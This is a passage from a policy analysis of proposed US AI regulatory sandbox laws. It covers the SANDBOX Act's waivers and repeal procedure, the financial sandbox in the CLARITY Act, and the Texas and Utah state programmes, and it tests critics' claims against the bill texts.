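Ten years is far longer than most tests need. Nabil cites research by the law professor Hilary Allen which found that most financial technology sandboxes allow between six months and two years. The coalition likewise calls a decade "far more time than could ever be necessary to pilot a project". Some products, such as medical devices, take years to evaluate, which could justify a longer period for them but not a ten-year limit for everything.

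### From waiver to repeal

Congress could also amend or repeal a rule permanently. Each year, soon after 1 May, the Director would send Congress a "special message" recommending changes to or repeal of rules that companies had been "able to operate safely without". Any member of Congress could then introduce a joint resolution to carry out some or all of the recommendations.

This message must list the rules that OSTP has waived or refused to waive, and explain why each "should be amended or repealed". The Director may also list other rules for repeal "for any reason". The bill does not provide for a finding that a rule had worked well and should stay. Read literally, the bill would require the Director to tell Congress why the lending rule should change even if the CFPB had turned down the lender because the rule protected borrowers.

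Supporters see the message as a way to learn from experience. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the sandbox to clinical trials and argues that its data could show Congress how to repeal outdated rules safely. But the sandbox would be less rigorous than a proper clinical trial, because the bill does not require a comparison group or a measure of success chosen in advance. The evidence would come largely from reports that companies write about their own products.

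Still, outdated rules are a real problem, and sandboxes can help regulators fix them. The R Street Institute cites a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 per cent of federal regulations had never been updated. According to a World Bank study cited by the Cato Institute, half of the agencies that run sandboxes said they had revised rules because of what they learned. Those agencies were drawing on their own programmes, whereas the SANDBOX Act has the White House make the recommendations.

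Congress would consider the resolution under a special procedure. A committee in either chamber would have ten legislative days to act before it lost control of the resolution. The House would then debate it for two hours and vote.

In the Senate, a minority can usually block a measure with a filibuster, which means refusing to end debate, and overcoming one takes 60 of the 100 votes. Kraus writes that repeal would need only majority votes, and the Tech Oversight Project also claims that the bill bypasses the filibuster. The American Prospect says it "likely" does, because the bill provides no time for Senate debate.

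The text does not support this. It prevents debate on whether to take up the resolution, but sets no limit on debate about the resolution itself. In the Senate, debate without a time limit can normally continue indefinitely. By contrast, the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress overturn recent agency rules, bars debate on taking up a resolution and also limits debate on the resolution itself to ten hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)*. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast-Track" or Expedited Procedures* (2003) warns that leaving out any one element of a fast track can create "significant opportunities for delay".

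So 41 senators could probably still block a repeal, and the resolution would lose its special status if Congress did not finish within 60 legislative days. This may be a drafting mistake, and one more sentence in the bill would fix it. The fix would matter a great deal because Congress has overturned 43 rules under the Congressional Review Act, 23 of them in 2025 and 2026. As Kraus notes, the SANDBOX Act would also apply to old rules and let Congress amend them.

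The coalition wrote that the bill would turn temporary exemptions into "a pathway to permanent industry carve-outs". "Pathway" is fair, but no waiver would become permanent automatically. Both chambers would have to pass the resolution, and the President would have to sign it or Congress override a veto. "Carve-outs" is less apt, because Congress would be changing the rule itself rather than extending anyone's exemption. If it repealed the CFPB's rule on credit refusals, every lender would benefit, including those that never used AI. The repeal might not be permanent either, because the SANDBOX Act, unlike the Congressional Review Act, does not bar an agency from writing substantially the same rule again without new authority from Congress.

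Nabil makes the opposite complaint, that annual reports and joint resolutions are too slow and "politically cumbersome" to turn lessons into better rules. Nabil's complaint is the more accurate one under the current text. The ten-year waivers are a more immediate concern than the fast track because they need no further vote in Congress once the Act passes.

### "A moratorium by another name"

The coalition also called the bill "a moratorium by another name", five months after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. This is wrong about state law, because the bill leaves state laws in force. It also directs OSTP to accept joint applications for projects that benefit from "both Federal and State regulatory relief". Joint applications would make little sense if a federal waiver already freed a company from state rules.

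The phrase makes more sense when applied to federal rules. A company with a renewed waiver could go ten years without federal enforcement of the rules the waiver covers, the same length as the moratorium the House wanted on states enforcing their own rules. But a waiver covers only the companies that apply and sign an agreement, while the moratorium would have covered every AI company. The comparison is strongest for waivers that the Director proposes, because a whole industry could use them.

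In its September 2026 report, the Center for American Progress called the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation", with innovation as a pretext, and left the word "moratorium" out of the title and summary. The bill is broad, given how many rules a company could ask to have waived, but "unprecedented" is more debatable. Goodwin, who is just as hostile to the bill, considers it "hardly on the vanguard" and sees it as an extension of what the Trump administration already does. Waivers for single companies and fast-track repeals both existed before. The bill would add a single White House programme, due to run for twelve years, through which companies could seek waivers of almost any agency's rules.

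### Proposals for a better sandbox

Nabil would keep the sandbox but redesign it to help regulators learn and improve their rules. Separate sandboxes for each sector would replace the one in the White House. The Food and Drug Administration could run one for medical devices, for example, while several regulators would share one for finance. Tests would last one to two years, with a few months' leeway. Companies would have to meet published entry requirements, and regulators would regularly evaluate the results and apply the lessons to every similar company.

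The Cato Institute also recommends limits on the scope and length of waivers, and suggests that someone should be able to veto both approvals and refusals, but it does not specify who. Giving the veto to the White House would worsen the problem the veto is meant to solve.

Nabil's version would answer most of the complaints about control because agencies would keep the final decision and no company would have a ten-year advantage over its competitors. It would also allow a waiver only where a rule "materially impedes" testing or use, so the lender would first have to show that the duty to explain credit refusals made its AI model harder to test or use.

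## Do the objections hold for financial and state sandboxes?

The AI sandbox that has gone furthest in Congress covers only finance. According to the House Financial Services Committee, Representatives French Hill, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the first version in August 2024, a year before Cruz's SANDBOX Act. They reintroduced it in July 2025 as H.R. 4801. Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Promote AI in Financial Services* (2025) lists four sponsors in each chamber, half of them Democrats, while Cruz's bill has no co-sponsors.

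Hill now chairs the committee, which approved the bill 33 to 19 in May 2026, according to ACA International (2026), the debt collectors' trade association. The amended text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026), went to the full House on 24 June. In July, senators included a version of the sandbox bill as section 10509 of a much longer cryptocurrency bill, the U.S. Senate's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (CLARITY Act).

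### How the financial sandbox would work

A nonbank lender that cannot explain why its AI model refused someone credit would apply to the CFPB. It would name the regulation it wants waived or modified and propose its own substitute, called an "alternative compliance strategy". For example, it might offer to have an employee review any refusal on request instead of giving specific reasons.

The lender would have to explain how it would manage the risks and why its substitute is "essential to the operation of the entity". It would also have to explain how the project would serve the public interest, widen access to financial products or promote consumer protection (any one is enough), and why it would not endanger the financial system or national security. If the lender showed that its application "more likely than not" met the standards, the CFPB would have to approve it.

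From then on, the CFPB could enforce the regulation only as the strategy sets out. Other federal financial agencies could not enforce it unless the strategy allowed it. All the agencies, including the CFPB, would keep their powers over fraud, market manipulation and "unsafe or unsound" practices, a term from banking law for conduct that puts an institution at risk.

The original companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), works in almost the same way but also includes the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Section 10509 leaves the SEC out. It differs from the SANDBOX Act in several ways:

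| | SANDBOX Act | CLARITY Act, section 10509 |
|---|---|---|
| What a company can have waived | Agency rules and guidance in any sector | Regulations that six financial agencies issue or enforce |
| Who decides | The agency, but the White House can overrule a refusal | The agency |
| If the agency misses its deadline | The White House may proceed, but needs a signed agreement | Automatic approval after a 120-day extension |
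| Longest waiver | Ten years, with renewals | No maximum |
| Reports of harm | Within 72 hours | No requirement in the bill |
| Names of participants | Public | Agencies' annual reports may not include them |

The financial bill therefore avoids the objection that a White House office could overrule expert regulators. It is also narrower, and seems not to cover the guidance on banks' quantitative models that Business Roundtable wants changed, because guidance is not a regulation. But the financial bill protects customers less than Cruz's bill, which at least requires a public notice and makes the agency weigh a product's benefits against specified risks to consumers.

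The approval test's "more likely than not" standard is also a poor way to judge a danger. Civil courts use it to decide what happened in the past, which is reasonable when one side has to win. Read literally, the test would require an agency that saw a 40 per cent chance of a project endangering the financial system to accept that the project had met the condition of not endangering it. Woodall (2026) makes much the same complaint in *Sandbox or Quicksand*, a report for the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform.

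However, the word "essential" could be a serious obstacle. Few established banks could honestly say that escaping one regulation was essential to operating the whole bank. But Woodall expects companies to claim that the cost of compliance makes it essential. Whether the regulator accepts that claim would depend largely on how strict the agency's leaders are.

### Approval by default

The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2025) wrote to the House committee on 9 December 2025. It mainly objected that automatic approval "reverses the appropriate burden of proof", because regulators would have to prove a product was dangerous before the deadline.

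The objection is wrong when an agency decides an application on time, since the company has to show that it meets the standards, but it is right when the agency misses the deadline. Public Citizen's phrase "automatically grant waivers" exaggerates Cruz's bill but accurately describes section 10509, under which an undecided application would "automatically be deemed approved and effective". Consumer Reports points out that the bill gives agencies no money to review applications.

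The bill provides for automatic approval at the end of the 120-day extension, but it does not specify what happens if an agency misses the first 120-day deadline without extending it. The terms of an automatically approved project are also unclear. An agency normally sets a project's limits, conditions and end date in its approval notice. Without a notice, the lender would presumably work under the terms it had proposed.

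Consumer Reports was less persuasive on the standard of evidence. It objected that applicants now need only "explain" a project's benefits, while the 2024 bill had asked applicants to "demonstrate" them. The U.S. Senate's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026), a summary from two Senate committee chairmen, uses "demonstrate". The Act's text is closer to the summary, because an application needs only an explanation but the company must still show that it probably meets the standards to win approval.

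After a refusal, a company could submit up to two more applications "substantially similar" to the rejected one. Consumer Reports warns that the bill does not define the phrase, so a company might keep reapplying with small changes until an agency gave in. Even a refused company would get some protection, because the agency could not take enforcement action over the proposed project for 30 days after the refusal, except by asking a court to stop it if it was dangerous.

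Consumer Reports would accept a sandbox for new uses of AI where the existing rules are unclear, with closer supervision than usual and protection for companies that try in good faith to comply. Laws on discrimination, privacy, safety, fraud and deception would stay fully in force. These terms would remove most of what makes the bill a waiver, but also give companies less reason to apply.

### Stopping a harmful project

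The day after Consumer Reports wrote, 64 organisations, including EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Public Citizen, sent the committee a letter, published by the legal advocacy group Public Justice (2025). The signatories claimed that the bill would let financial firms use AI "without regulatory supervision, oversight, or enforcement". This overstates the bill's effect, because a waiver covers only the regulations a company names, and the agency can still enforce whatever requirements replace them.

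The letter's objection about what happens when something goes wrong is stronger. The signatories wrote that if a project presented an "immediate danger" to consumers, the agency could not withdraw the waiver without a court order, and by then the harm would have spread. Section 10509 does direct agencies to go to court in such a case, and it gives them no general power to revoke an approval.

However, agencies must write rules on what happens to a company that breaks its strategy, and those rules could include ending the project. An agency can also attach "any additional limitations or conditions" when it approves an application, so a careful CFPB could reserve the right to shut a project down. Woodall says the bill does not give regulators the authority to impose the limits they need, including a "kill-switch". The text seems to give them that authority but does not require them to use it,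 and they could not use it on an application they had approved by default.

According to Woodall, the House version adds a power to issue cease-and-desist orders, but only against a project that is causing "unmitigable or irreparable harm". An agency that waited for irreparable harm would act too late for the people already affected.

The letter also warned about AI systems that collect debts. The federal Fair Debt Collection Practices Act bans harassment and lets debtors sue. Under a CFPB regulation, a collector who calls more than seven times in seven days about a particular debt is presumed to be harassing the debtor. A company with an automated caller could ask to replace that limit with its own. The statute would still ban harassment, but debtors would lose the simplest way to prove it.

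Branch testified to the committee on behalf of Public Citizen the same day and asked Congress for a federal "floor" of AI protections that states could exceed. Section 10509 does not create that floor, but it also does not restrict what states can do.

### Could customers still sue?

After the sandbox appeared in the CLARITY Act, 78 organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 31 July 2026, asking senators to oppose any bill that contains the sandbox. In the letter, included in Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2026), they warned that people harmed by AI would have "little to no path for redress" if financial firms received waivers.

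Section 10509 limits enforcement only by the six federal agencies, so customers, state attorneys general and state regulators could still bring the cases they can bring now. But unlike the SANDBOX Act, it has no clause that expressly protects private lawsuits.

The borrower who receives no proper explanation might also find it harder to win in court, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's good-faith defence fits this sandbox better than Cruz's. The CFPB itself would approve the lender's strategy, under procedures it had written. The lender could also argue that it had broken no rule by following the strategy, because the bill describes it as a way "to comply with the regulation". A court might disagree, but the 78 organisations have a stronger case on this point than critics of the SANDBOX Act.

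Critics who describe "full waivers of civil rights, consumer, and investor protection laws" overstate what a firm could escape, as does Woodall, who writes of exemptions from federal statutes. Under the bill, a company can ask only to have a regulation waived or modified, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself would still apply. The confusion may come from the bill's definition of an AI test project, which mentions statutes.

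Waiving regulations could weaken civil rights protections because proving discrimination often depends on the detail in those regulations. Consumer Reports particularly worries about disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended that. This matters for AI lending because a model has no intentions to prove. However, Consumer Reports was also urging the CFPB at the time to keep disparate impact in its lending rules. If the agency dropped the principle, every lender would benefit without needing a sandbox.

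### The small-firm claim

The Consumer Federation of America (2026) sent its own letter to the Senate leaders on 5 August. The group said the "AI Sandbox" in Title V of the CLARITY Act would let firms seek exemptions "merely by averring that they are small businesses" with an innovative technology, and that the provision was another attempt to preempt state AI laws.

Neither claim fits section 10509. It doesn't limit company size, so JPMorgan could apply, and it has no clause on state law. The federation seems to have been describing a different sandbox in the same title, section 10501, which the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission would run for "new or emerging technology", including AI.

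That sandbox is for firms with no more than 25 employees and $10 million in annual revenue. A firm's application would have to identify the risks to investors and show why the firm needed each exemption. The firm could take no more than $20 million from customers and investors in the sandbox, and each commission could approve only 20 projects a year. The commissions would have 180 business days to decide. If they had not refused by then, the firm could start.

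The federation also argued that the size limits would reward firms for staying small. This is plausible, because a firm that hired a 26th employee would no longer qualify. But participation lasts two years and can be extended by at most one, so a firm would gain little by holding back its growth for long.

The federation was right that Title V preempts some state law, but wrong to call it preemption of state AI laws. Section 10501 overrides only state securities and commodities laws that require a firm to register or otherwise regulate its activity as a security or commodity. States could still prosecute fraud and enforce their general consumer protection laws. A state AI law would normally survive too, because the sandbox leaves firms subject to state laws that are not specifically about securities or commodities.

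Section 10501 goes further than section 10509 in one respect that the federation did not mention. It lets firms ask for exemptions from statutes, specifically provisions of the securities laws and the Commodity Exchange Act.

### Secrecy and incentives

Woodall's report makes the fullest case against the financial sandbox. Its most original argument is that if a company can escape a regulation only by using AI, it has a reason to use AI where it otherwise would not. The bill requires a project to make "substantial use" of AI but does not define "substantial". Its definition of AI is also wide enough to cover credit-scoring models, so lenders that already run these models within the existing rules could ask for relief from those rules.

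Woodall also objects to the secrecy. Companies would not have to tell customers that they were part of a test or let them opt out. The public could not comment on applications, although it can comment on many bank mergers and branch closures. Since the agencies' reports to Congress may not name participants, a borrower might never find out that the lender had a waiver. The ACLU's September statement raises a similar concern about missing notices. Cruz's bill is much more open, and the financial bill's sponsors could copy its disclosure rules without giving up anything else.

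Woodall warns of "decade-long or even permanent" waivers. The bill requires an end date for every project, so a permanent waiver would be hard to reconcile with the text, but nothing prevents a very distant date or repeated extensions. The only fixed period in the bill is a minimum of one year.

The sponsors have said less in reply than their critics have said against them. At the May meeting, Hill presented the committee's bills as promoting innovation and "strengthening consumer protections" while keeping regulation up to date. ACA International reports that members praised the sandbox for keeping the United States competitive while making sure that consumer protections "aren't entirely bypassed". The text supports that modest claim, but the claim does not explain why approval should be automatic or why participants' names should be secret.

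Here too, the AI safety groups (the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI) did not sign either of the two coalition letters.

On 15 September 2026 the CLARITY Act failed a procedural vote in the Senate, 49 to 50. The AI sandbox takes up 19 pages of a bill that also covers cryptocurrency exchanges, interest on stablecoins and ethics rules, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators think about the sandbox.

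### Texas and Utah

States have already passed laws creating their own sandboxes, and the Alliance for Secure AI's chief executive prefers these to a federal one. State sandboxes can waive only state requirements, so Texas, for example, could not excuse a lender from the CFPB's rule on credit refusals.

Texas created its sandbox programme in the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, which took effect in January 2026. The Department of Information Resources runs the programme, and a company needs approval from the department and any other relevant agency. An approved company can test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without a licence or registration that state law would otherwise require.

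During a test in the Texas sandbox, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish the company for breaking a "law or regulation" that the state has waived. So Texas can waive statutes, which neither the SANDBOX Act nor section 10509 allows. By that measure, the Texas sandbox is more of a waiver than the sandboxes in the federal bills that consumer groups have fought.

It also has firmer limits. The Act's own prohibitions stay in force, including those on AI designed to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Companies must report every quarter, and the department can recommend removing any company whose system poses an undue risk to the public. Cruz's bill does not expressly list such a risk as a ground for revocation.

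Utah's 2024 programme uses "regulatory mitigation agreements" between a company and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. An agreement can give the company time to correct a violation before it faces a penalty, reduce its fines, or specify when it must compensate users. The company must still meet every requirement that the agreement does not expressly waive or change. Under the original law, an agreement lasts twelve months, and the office can extend it once for another twelve.

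In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The agreement covers about 190 common medicines and excludes drugs such as painkillers and treatments for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system can renew those medicines without a doctor's approval. Public Citizen objected that AI should not renew prescriptions by itself.

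This is a waiver, since a company would normally need a licensed professional to make that decision. But it is also a staged test, in which the state sees evidence before the doctors step back. Neither federal bill requires anything like this. The evidence is limited, because even if the doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a medicine that thousands of people take, that could mean dozens of wrong renewals.

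The objection about lasting deregulation is weaker for state sandboxes. Utah's two-year maximum is within the range that Hilary Allen found for most financial technology sandboxes. Texas allows three years, which is longer than most but much shorter than the ten years in Cruz's bill.
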